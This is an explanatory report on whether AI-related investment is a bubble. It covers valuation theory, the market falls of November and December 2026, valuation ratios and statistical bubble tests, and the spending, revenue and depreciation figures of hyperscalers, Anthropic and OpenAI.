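# Is AI Investment a Bubble? The Indicators and the Estimated Odds

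## What a bubble is, and how AI investment has gone since 2023

A financial bubble is a price, or a level of investment, well above what future earnings can justify. Since 2023, investors, economists and executives have argued over whether artificial intelligence (AI) has produced one, both in the shares of companies that make AI systems or supply their makers and in investment in data centers, the buildings that house the computers those systems run on. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that estimates AI-related capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) at about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031.

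### Price and fundamental value

To call a price too high, one needs an idea of the right price. Finance uses fundamental value: the value today of all the cash that investors can expect an asset to pay, discounted for time and risk. For a company,

F = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

where C₁ is the cash expected next year, C₂ the cash expected the year after, and r the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and for bearing the risk. The market price P is then

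P = F + B

and B is the bubble part, whatever buyers pay beyond fundamental value.

Buyers usually pay it because they expect to sell to somebody else for more. They can do this even when they know that B could vanish. Suppose investors demand 8% a year and see a one-in-ten chance each year that B vanishes. They will still hold the asset if B grows by 20% in every year that it survives, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. Other theories don't assume such careful buyers. In those, optimists set the price because pessimists find it costly or dangerous to bet against a rising share.

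The trouble is that only P appears on a screen. An analyst has to estimate F, and any gap between the price and that estimate mixes two things:

price − estimated F = B + (true F − estimated F)

The second term is the analyst's own error, and we can't separate it from the first by looking at the price. For example, if a share will pay $1 next year, its payments will grow at a steady rate g forever, and investors demand an 8% return, the formula above simplifies to 1/(0.08 − g). The share is worth $20 if growth is 3% and about $33 if growth is 5%. If it trades at $33, an analyst who expects 3% growth finds a $13 bubble while one who expects 5% finds none, and it could take decades to learn who was right.

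Economists call this the joint-test problem, because every test of whether a price is wrong also tests the model used to estimate the right price. Wang and Chen take this point from the economist Eugene Fama and do not claim to escape the problem. They ask for several kinds of evidence at once (a wide and growing gap, explosive prices, extreme sentiment, weak sales) before anyone calls part of the market a bubble. That is sensible, but several of these signs could mislead for the same reason. If AI will earn far more than analysts assume, the gap, the prices and the excitement would look much the same as they would in a bubble.

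### Shares, building and debt

People who call AI a bubble may mean that the shares are overpriced, that companies are building more data centers than customers will pay to use, or that the borrowing behind the construction is fragile. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A data center could earn back its cost over fifteen years and still bankrupt its owner if the loans fall due in five. A company could overbuild while its shares stay reasonably priced, because investors have already lowered the share price to account for the waste. And shares could be very overpriced with hardly any debt behind them, so that a crash would hurt few people besides the shareholders.

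None of the three claims requires AI to disappoint. The usual example is the dot-com boom, the rush into internet shares in the late 1990s. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index of shares on the Nasdaq exchange, rose about 600% from 1995 to March 2000 and then fell 78%. Search, online shopping and cloud computing still became central to the economy, much as enthusiasts had predicted. But $100 put into the index at the peak was worth $22 at the bottom, while $100 invested at the much lower prices of 1995 was still worth about $154.

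### The layers of the AI industry

Different parts of the AI industry also have to be valued separately. Nvidia sells chips at a profit today, while a start-up selling an AI assistant may have little more than a forecast of profit. Wang and Chen therefore assess whether each layer of the industry is in a bubble. The table follows their analysis, with some layers merged.

| Layer | What it sells | What supports its value | Where price could outrun value |
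|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running AI (Nvidia, AMD) | Large profits already earned, helped by scarcity | Customers may cut their spending |
| Cloud | Rented computing, above all from hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data centers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet) | Strong finances and other lines of business | Spending may run ahead of what customers pay |
| Data centers | Buildings, power and cooling | Demand for space and electricity | Power shortages; doubt over how long equipment stays useful |
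| Model developers | AI models and access to them (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Fast-growing revenue | Optimistic profit margins; suppliers funding their own customers |
| Applications | Software built on the models | Adoption by businesses | Rivals can offer much the same product |

As of May 2026, they judged AI to be a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw the greatest danger in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-center projects. The big listed suppliers looked better supported to them.

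That last judgment calls for some caution. People and businesses pay for applications, application companies pay model developers, model developers rent computing from cloud companies, and cloud companies buy chips. Investors also put in money, so chipmakers and cloud companies can prosper for years before the final customers pay enough to cover the costs. A chipmaker's current profits are real, but its fundamental value depends on whether they continue, which depends on the companies and customers whose spending supports its sales.

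### From ChatGPT to the autumn 2026 peak

The rise began after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The market value of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, passed $1 trillion in 2023, $4 trillion in July 2025 and $5 trillion that October. In January 2025, it fell 17%, or about $600 billion, in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched American ones and had apparently cost far less to develop.

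Talk of a bubble spread during 2025, including among executives and investors. That October, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund both warned that share prices could fall sharply. Prices kept rising for another year. Nvidia's market value reached a record of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October 2026, and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, set a record on October 6.

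### The falls of November and December 2026

On November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4% to 7,354, its largest one-day drop since April 2025, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) shows that losses varied a good deal by type of company. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia lost 17.3% and 9.3%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, lost 9.8%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment for data centers, lost 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which all have large businesses outside AI, lost between 2% and 4%.

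Reporters blamed the midterm elections of November 3. According to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026), investors feared that the shift of control in Congress would slow the construction of data centers. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, gave much the same reason. This explanation doesn't quite fit the timing, because the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had risen 3% on November 4, the first trading day after the vote. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the result meant for AI, or reporters may have attributed the fall to the election because it was the biggest recent event.

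Reports on Nvidia's leadership that month conflict, mainly because the facts kept changing. A week later, on November 12, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, would stand in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia board rules out Huang return and searches for new CEO* (2026) reported that the chair of the board ruled out his return on November 18. On November 23, Nvidia announced that the board had unanimously reinstated Huang, while independent directors continued to investigate reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The resignation therefore cannot have caused the fall of November 5, but it could well have contributed to the next one, on November 20, when Nvidia had an interim chief and Huang was not expected back.

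Between the two falls, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. On November 18 it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The planned range had been $70 to $78, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026), and a private funding round in May had valued the company at $965 billion. The IPO price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Including the extra shares the underwriting banks bought, the sale raised $93.5 billion.

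Anthropic's shares opened on November 19 at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) put the closing value at roughly $1.75 trillion, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. The two probably counted different shares. Dividing each value by the closing price gives about 18 billion shares for the first and 13.4 billion for the second. The larger number fits a "fully diluted" count, which includes shares that employees and others may receive later. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price was also fully diluted, so it should be compared with the $1.75 trillion. On that count, the public bought only about 6% of the company, and the price of those shares determined the value of the rest.

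The next day the market fell again. The S&P 500 lost 3.7% and ended more than 10% below its October record, a drop that investors call a correction (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*). The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3% and Nvidia 14% (Inquisitr, 2026, *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*). Rennison (2026), in *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify*, attributed the drop to doubt that future profits would justify the debt-fueled building, new political hurdles for data centers after the midterms, supply shortages, and the leadership crisis at Nvidia. The market fell even though Nvidia had reported very large profits that same week.

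Huang's return on November 23 sent Nvidia's shares up nearly 30% in a day, which suggests that much of their November loss was due to Huang and little of it to demand for chips. Anthropic's shares did not rally with Nvidia's. Before trading opened on November 24, they stood at $82.59, below the offer price and 26% below the first trade five days earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

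On December 4 the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 7,297 and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% to 24,187. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) attributed the drop to a report that Nvidia would miss the deadline for a quarterly filing and to reports that OpenAI's revenue was behind its internal target. The fall was mainly in AI shares. An hour before the close, more companies in the S&P 500 were up than down, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Both indexes closed within 1% of their November 5 levels, though the Nasdaq Composite was about 12% below its October record.

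Interest rates were a slower-acting cause throughout the period. When rates rise, investors demand a higher r, and cash due far in the future loses the most value. If r goes from 8% to 9%, $100 due next year loses about 1% of its value today, and $100 due in ten years loses about 9%. Much of the cash investors hope to get from AI companies is many years away, and higher borrowing costs also make data centers more expensive. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, a common benchmark for r, rose from 4.84% on November 5 to 5.02% on December 4, and traders expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its own rate the following week. But the yield fell on both of those days, so while rates may help explain the month's drift, they explain its worst day poorly.

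### Why a fall does not prove a bubble

P can fall because either B or F has shrunk, so a crash alone doesn't show that there was a bubble. Nearly every cause that reporters gave for the November fall could lower F. For example, AI companies will have less computing to sell if voters block data centers, and higher interest rates make the same future cash worth less today. An investor could have paid a fair price in October and still lost money in November because the news was bad.

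Prices can also fall too far. Nvidia regained about 9% the day after the DeepSeek scare and was worth $5 trillion within the year, and the S&P 500 went through a correction in March 2025 before rising to new records. Falls of this size are common with or without a bubble, so another one would be weak evidence that AI investment is a bubble. The recoveries are equally weak evidence that it isn't, because a bubble can keep growing after a scare.

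Anthropic's first days of trading are slightly better evidence that prices had strayed from value. Between the first trade and the morning of November 24, the company's market value fell by about half a trillion dollars. Most of the value of such a company lies in earnings that are years away, and investors can hardly have learned enough about those earnings in five days to justify so large a drop. So at least one of the two prices was probably far from the company's true value, though the joint-test problem makes it hard to say whether it was the high one, the low one or both.

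## What share prices show: valuation ratios, statistical tests and past booms

To judge a share price without forecasting decades of cash flows, analysts usually divide it by earnings per share. The trailing P/E uses earnings over the past year, and the forward P/E uses analysts' forecasts for the next twelve months. The CAPE ratio, which the economist Robert Shiller made popular, uses average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, which reduces the effect of any one very good or very bad year. Suppose a share costs $100, and the company earned $4 per share last year, is expected to earn $5 next year, and has averaged $2.50 over the past decade after inflation. Its trailing P/E is 25, its forward P/E is 20 and its CAPE is 40. The faster a company's earnings have grown, the further apart these ratios will be.

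### Ratios in 2000 and 2026

The table compares the dot-com peak with the AI boom. For 2000, it uses Cisco in place of Nvidia because Cisco sold the networking equipment that the internet boom depended on.

| | Around the 2000 peak | Late 2025 | Near the 2026 peak | After the November 5 fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, forward P/E | about 25 | about 22 | 19.0 | 17.7 |
| US market, CAPE | 44.2 | close to 40 | 40.3 | 38.9 |
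| Nvidia (Cisco in 2000), price over latest quarter's earnings × 4 | over 100 | about 40 | about 22 | about 14.5 |

*Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) puts the ratio at 40.3, using data up to September 9. The ratio had passed 40 only once before, around the dot-com peak. On November 6 it was 38.91 according to the tracking website Multpl, compared with a long-run average of 17.45. *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (The Culled Criterion, 2026) quotes the 38.91 figure, along with FactSet data showing that the forward P/E fell from 19.0 on September 30 to 17.7 on November 6.

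Shares got cheaper relative to expected earnings during 2026, even as their prices rose. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reported that by October 21 the index had risen 13.3% since January and expected earnings had risen 31%, which lowered the forward P/E by 13.5%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7, Below Its 10-Year Average* (2026) reported that after the November 5 fall the ratio was 17.7, its lowest since November 2023 and below its ten-year average of 19.1. By then earnings estimates had risen 34% over the year and prices 7%, which implies a ratio of about 22 at the end of 2025.

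Nvidia's ratio fell much further, because its earnings doubled in about a year while its share price fell by a quarter. It earned $2.70 per share in the quarter it reported on November 17, against $1.30 a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The shares closed that day at $156.14, according to The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Catch A Bid, As Earnings Beat-and-Raise Clears First Hurdle* (2026), or 14.5 times annual earnings at the latest quarter's rate. In October 2025, when the company was worth $5 trillion, its roughly 24 billion shares cost about $208 each, or 40 times annual earnings at the year-earlier rate.

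### Comparing shares with bonds

The inverse of a P/E is the earnings yield, which is earnings as a percentage of the share price. A CAPE of 40 means an earnings yield of 1/40, or 2.5%. A ten-year Treasury bond yields about 5%, so it seems to pay twice as much with far less risk.

That comparison makes shares look worse than they are. The bond's 5% is nominal, because its payments are fixed in dollars and inflation reduces what they can buy. The 2.5% on shares is real, because companies can usually raise their prices with inflation. If inflation runs at 2.5% a year, the bond's real yield is also about 2.5%. Shares are still a poor deal at that yield, because investors normally want a higher return for the risk of holding them.

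Measured by forward earnings, the market offers investors a fair amount of extra return for risk, rather than almost none. A forward P/E of 17.7 is an earnings yield of 5.65%. The Culled Criterion compares this with a Treasury yield of 4.86% and finds a margin of only 0.79 points, but this calculation also subtracts a nominal yield from a real one. After adjusting for inflation of 2.5%, the margin would be a little over 3 points.

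### Will the earnings last?

People who think AI shares are reasonably priced reply that CAPE is badly out of date. Its ten-year average of earnings includes years when Nvidia mainly sold graphics cards for video games, and a company that doubles its profit in a year looks expensive against any long average. This is a good but incomplete reply. Cisco in 2000 needed many years of rapid growth to justify its price, whereas Nvidia has already had several.

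But a low P/E is only reassuring if the earnings continue. If Nvidia's profits halved, its ratio of 14.5 would become 29 at the same share price. Duprey (2026), in *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap*, warned that a few shaky assumptions could erase the apparent discount. Under the simple valuation formula from the previous section, a ratio of 14.5 would fit profits growing at about 1% a year forever, if Nvidia paid out everything it earned and investors demanded 8% a year. That ratio is strangely low for a company whose revenue has just doubled, unless many investors expect its profits to fall.

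Nvidia's leadership crisis also accounted for part of the low ratio. *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026) covered results released after a 28% selloff and before Huang's return.

The valuation of the whole index also depends on earnings forecasts that may prove too high. FactSet put S&P 500 earnings at $367.07 per share for 2026 and forecast $427.70 for 2027, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). Over the past 25 years, analysts' forecasts a year ahead have been 5.9% too high on average. An error of that size would raise the ratio of the index's December 4 level to its 2027 earnings only from 17.1 to 18.1. However, analysts overestimated earnings in only 16 of those years, so their largest overestimates must have been much higher than the average. A building boom also temporarily raises the index's earnings, because Nvidia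 records the revenue from a chip sale immediately while its customers spread the cost over several years as depreciation.

Even if CAPE measures value accurately, it is nearly useless for timing the market. Leger found that it has little power to predict returns over one to five years. It does better over 16 years, and Leger's model, which uses CAPE, predicts that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year before inflation. That would be a very low return, but the prediction rests on only about nine separate 16-year periods, because Shiller's data begin in the 1870s.

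### How the PSY test works

Another approach is to study how a price moves, regardless of the level of earnings. Buyers stay in a bubble only if it keeps growing, so a price that contains a large bubble should accelerate. Economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu designed the PSY test to detect that acceleration, and central banks now use it to monitor markets.

The test begins by assuming that there is no bubble and that the price follows a random walk, in which each month's price is last month's plus an unpredictable change. The researcher then fits

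yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = α + β yₜ₋₁ + (recent changes) + error

where y is usually the logarithm of the price, or of the price divided by dividends. In a random walk β is zero, because the level of the price doesn't help to predict its next move. A negative β means that the price tends to return to some average. A positive β means that the price grows faster the higher it gets, which economists call explosive. Statisticians know this as a unit-root test, and the PSY version is "right-tailed" because only large positive scores count against the random walk.

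A single regression over thirty years of data could miss a two-year bubble, so the researcher repeats it over every stretch of months above a minimum length. For the 372 months from 1975 to 2005, the usual rule sets that minimum at about 38 months. For each month, the researcher keeps the highest score from all the stretches ending that month. The highest of many scores can be large by chance, so the researcher runs the same procedure on thousands of simulated random walks to learn how large chance scores can be. An episode starts when the real score first rises above a level that random walks rarely reach, and ends when it drops back below.

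In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the test on the Nasdaq Composite for those years. It flagged May 1996 and the months from November 1999 to March 2000. Even in the dot-com boom, the highest score was 2.199, only just above the 5% threshold of 2.175.

### What the test finds in AI shares

*Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) applied the test to the Nasdaq and to the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. For the individual shares, it controlled for movements in the market and the industry. It found speculative bubbles from December 2022 to January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in all of the seven except Apple. A follow-up by the same authors, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), reported "clear signs of bubble exuberance" in most of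 the seven, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia. It warned that people who own index funds may be less diversified than they think.

The 2025 study's findings for earlier years show how hard these results are to interpret. Basele and colleagues also found bubbles between 2017 and 2021, with some of the longest in Nvidia. The company lost about two-thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022. But it was worth less than $1 trillion throughout the supposed bubble and $5 trillion by October 2025, so people who bought at almost any price in those years and held their shares made a large profit.

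*The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector* (Maghyereh and Awartani, 2025) found similar results in daily data for twelve companies from 2014 to January 2025. Its tests rejected the no-bubble assumption for every company except Salesforce, although three of the rejections held only at the weak 10% level. I would give this study less weight because it describes its data as ratios of dividends to prices, yet Tesla, Amazon, Netflix and ServiceNow paid no dividends in that period. It is therefore unclear what the test measured for a third of the sample.

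### Can a new technology look like a bubble?

Chen and colleagues argue that the test goes wrong just when people most want to use it. In their model, a new technology raises the growth of dividends for some years, and the extra growth then fades. Call the extra growth in year t δₜ, and let T be the value today of all the extra growth still to come. With ρ as a discount factor a little below 1 (about 0.97 for yearly US data), T follows

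Tₜ₊₁ = (Tₜ − δₜ₊₁)/ρ

while a bubble b is expected to follow

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ/ρ

In the early years, before the technology pays off, δ is close to zero and the two equations are almost the same. A rational investor waiting for real profits will push up the price much as a speculator would.

To measure how often the test wrongly finds a bubble, they simulated markets with a technology shock but no bubble. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. It did so in 93% of simulations when they used prices with the trend removed, and in 100% when they used the price–dividend ratio. Those rates depend on the set-up. In one extension, where investors are uncertain about the technology and learn about it over time, the false-alarm rate for the price–dividend ratio rose from 10.4% to 29.0%.

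To correct for this, they estimate how much of the price technology can explain and test only the rest. They take a training period that they assume had no bubble, 1975 to 1990 in the dot-com case, and estimate how prices then moved with productivity, investment in information technology (IT) and patents. They use that relationship to predict prices in the boom, subtract the predicted price from the actual one, and run the PSY test on the remainder. For the dot-com years, the May 1996 signal disappears, but the signal from December 1999 to March 2000 remains. For the AI rally of 2020–2025, the remainder shows no explosive behavior, including when they vary the starting assumptions and try 121 different training periods.

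Chen and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove speculation was absent. A boom can inflate the measures they use for the adjustment, because companies with high share prices can more easily raise money to spend on computers and research. If every $1 of bubble raises the predicted price by 60 cents, the adjustment removes 60% of the bubble along with the real effect of the technology. The dot-com result still holds, because a signal appeared even though the adjustment may have hidden part of it, but this problem casts much more doubt on the AI result.

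I think the problem is particularly serious for AI. Data centers and chips are a large part of recent IT investment, and half of the bubble debate is about whether companies are overspending on them. An adjustment that treats this spending as evidence of value comes close to assuming that the spending is justified. The relationship between prices and the technology measures also failed stability tests in both periods, and the data stop before the 2026 peak.

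The two groups also disagree about individual companies. After the adjustment, Chen and colleagues still found explosive signals in Tesla and Apple, but Apple is the one company in which Basele and colleagues found no sign of a bubble during the AI period. Only Tesla looks suspicious by both methods. The disagreement is an example of the joint-test problem, because each group defines a normal price differently.

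### What happened after earlier run-ups

One can also look, without relying on theory, at what happened to other industries whose shares rose very fast. Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance, has argued that big price rises do not predict low returns. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) tested this claim in *Bubbles for Fama*, using the shares of American industries from 1926 to 2014.

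"Bubbles for Fama" defines a run-up as a return of at least 100% over two years, both before and after subtracting the market's return, and at least 50% over five years. It defines a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point within the following two years to a later point in that period. It found 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed, and repeated the exercise with lower and higher thresholds.

| Minimum two-year run-up | Number of cases | Crashed within two years | Average return over the next two years, relative to the market |
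|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

For comparison, an industry picked at random had a 14% chance of a crash in any two-year period. Fama was right about average returns at the 100% threshold, because the industries that kept rising made up for those that crashed. Prices in the 21 that crashed rose another 30% on average before the peak, so an investor who bet against them immediately could have lost a lot of money before the crash. Greenwood and colleagues found similar results outside the United States, where 53 of 107 run-ups crashed.

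The high crash rates are based on few cases, and those cases overlap. The 80% figure comes from only 15 run-ups. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as four separate run-ups around 2000, although all four were part of the dot-com boom.

Whether AI shares met the 100% threshold depends on which shares are counted. The Nasdaq Composite did not, because it took more than two years to roughly double from its October 2022 low, and the rest of the market rose too. American chipmakers almost certainly did. Nvidia's market value rose from about $360 billion at the end of 2022 to about $3.3 trillion at the end of 2024. The other chipmakers were together worth a little over $1 trillion at the start, so the group's value would have nearly tripled even if they had gained nothing. The S&P 500 returned about 58% over the same two years.

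On that rough estimate, the warning applied in 2024, when a crash was more likely than not, judging by past booms. Nvidia's worst fall over the next year and a half was about 37% at closing prices, just short of the study's definition of a crash, and the shares went on to new records. By October 2026 the signal was weaker. Nvidia had gained about 90% in two years, well under 100% after subtracting the market's rise. Even if chipmakers' shares collapsed in 2027, the study would probably record their run-up as one that didn't crash, because it counts only crashes within two years.

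Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups were more likely to crash when volatility was rising, companies were issuing many new shares, prices were accelerating and younger companies had made unusually large gains. Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 fits the pattern of heavy share issuance, although one sale is not an industry-wide surge. Fast revenue growth, the main defense of today's AI prices, did not help identify which American run-ups would crash.

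## What company accounts and contracts show: spending, revenue, debt and circular deals

Accounts and contracts show the building boom more directly than share prices do, because they record how much companies spend on AI, how much their customers pay, and who covers the difference.

### Cahn's calculation

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made the best-known estimate of how much revenue the spending requires. His *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, started from the $50 billion a year that Nvidia was about to earn from AI chips. Running the chips in data centers costs roughly as much as buying them, which brings the total to $100 billion. To cover that at a 50% profit margin, the businesses using the chips need $200 billion of revenue. Even generous guesses for the big technology companies' AI revenue left a shortfall of $125 billion. In June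 2024, Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* repeated the calculation with Nvidia's sales at about $150 billion a year, which raised the required revenue to $600 billion.

The first article described the $200 billion as "lifetime revenue", meaning everything that one year's chips must earn before they wear out or become obsolete. Press reports often turned this into a yearly figure, as Tom's Hardware did in *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*. Cahn encouraged this confusion by subtracting one year's revenue from a lifetime requirement. The lifetime and yearly figures would match if companies bought the same number of chips every year. If each year's chips had to earn $600 billion over five years, they would have to earn $120 billion a year, and five years' worth of chips running at once would have to earn $600 billion a year. In a boom, the yearly figure is lower because companies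 bought most of their chips recently.

In July 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised the revenue requirement to $1.5 trillion, which is the amount that 2026's spending must eventually bring in. For everything bought since ChatGPT, the requirement rose to about $3 trillion. A TechCrunch article, excerpted in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Loses Top Exec Fidji Simo*, mistakenly called the $1.5 trillion "spending", but spending was about half that.

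Cahn estimated the revenue needed from each year's equipment at $200 billion for 2023, $600 billion for 2024, $840 billion for 2025 and $1.5 trillion for 2026. If each amount is spread evenly over five years, the industry now needs about $630 billion a year, the fairest number to compare with current revenue.

The method is rough and has changed over time. In 2023 the first doubling covered energy, but by 2026 it covered buildings and other equipment. The early version left out profit for cloud companies; in the latest, they share the 50% margin with the companies that sell AI products. Cahn also warns that estimating the cost from Nvidia's chips increasingly understates it, because memory has become expensive and companies are buying more chips from other suppliers.

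### The payback condition

A lifetime total leaves out when the money has to arrive. Wang and Chen give a yearly test:

AI revenue ≥ capital spending/L + running costs + r × K

Here L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the capital invested, and r is the return that lenders and shareholders require. Suppose a company invests $1 trillion, pays $100 billion a year in running costs, and has a 10% cost of capital. The company needs 200 + 100 + 100 = $400 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, and 333 + 100 + 100 = $533 billion a year if it lasts three.

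Cahn's rule gives the same answer on the five-year assumption. Spending of $750 billion would require revenue of $300 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over five years. With a three-year life, the total falls to $1.2 trillion, but the company needs $400 billion a year, so the lower total can be harder to reach.

The formula is a little too strict, because it applies the 10% to the full trillion even after the company has recovered part of it. Treating the investment like a loan repaid in equal installments lowers the two answers to about $364 billion and $502 billion. The formula also assumes that everything lasts equally long, although buildings and power connections outlast chips. If chips are half the investment and the rest lasts 15 years, cutting the chips' life from five years to three raises the yearly requirement by $67 billion instead of $133 billion.

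### How long do the chips last?

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused hyperscalers of assuming too long a life for their chips when they calculate depreciation. He argued that new chips arrive so quickly that old ones lose their value in two or three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

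For example, buying $60 billion of chips adds $10 billion a year to expenses if the cost is spread over six years, or $20 billion a year over three. If the chips last only three years, a company that assumes six overstates its profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years and has to record the missing cost later. Either way, the company has already spent the same cash. But while purchases grow every year, the overstated profit on new chips can hide the delayed costs of old ones.

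The companies reply that they use chips for much longer than three years. Chips that can no longer train the best models can still run models that answer users' questions. Google has said that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips are still in full use, and Nvidia told analysts that customers still heavily used chips it released in 2020. However, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumed server life to five and a half years.

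The rent an old chip earns matters more than whether it still works. Sequoia Capital raised this problem in 2024, when Nvidia announced a chip with 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money. A dollar spent on the new chip buys twice as much computing, so the owner of an older chip should have to halve the rent, unless computing is scarce.

Computing capacity was scarce in late 2026. According to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), Anthropic was paying significantly more for short-term computing than for comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. For now, that supports the hyperscalers' case that old equipment stays useful. But a shortage makes old equipment look more durable than it is, and the current building boom may end the shortage.

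### Spending and cash

Four companies do much of the building. The table shows their 2026 forecasts (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), along with their cloud growth and free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*).

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 forecast | Free cash flow, third quarter | Cloud revenue, change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
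| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | +39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | +103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | +48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | none sold |
| Total | $720–740 billion | −$26.1 billion | |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some press reports put their 2026 plans above $740 billion, but that is now the top of the range because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, after outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. The delay also made Microsoft's cash flow look better. Alphabet's cash flow looked worse because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up an inventory of its own AI chips to sell.

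A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings or raise money elsewhere, but it can still be profitable. Data centers require cash at the start and earn it back over years, and all four companies still make operating profits. 王 reported that S&P Global expects six large builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

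Demand has grown too. Annualized revenue at the three cloud businesses was about $157 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, based on the growth rates in the table and their latest sales. But that increase includes ordinary cloud services, Google's chip sales, and payments that OpenAI and Anthropic may be making with investors' money.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

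Two non-cash charges add up to more than Anthropic's loss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) lists $1.96 billion for matching employees' donations and $1.07 billion for paying staff in shares. Without these charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. The share-based pay is still a real cost because it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company.

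The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of how the business performed. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

The cost of computing is more worrying. It rose from about $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion, or from 48% of revenue to 58%, so extra computing used up nearly 80 cents of every extra dollar of revenue. The quarter included $5 billion of the expensive short-term capacity, which Anthropic hopes to replace with cheaper long-term contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, which suggests competition is limiting what developers can charge.

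OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders rely on leaks and on run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. That figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It is a loose measure because one unusually good month counts twelve times. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding subscription income to a forecast of customers' usage over a year, and put the company's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

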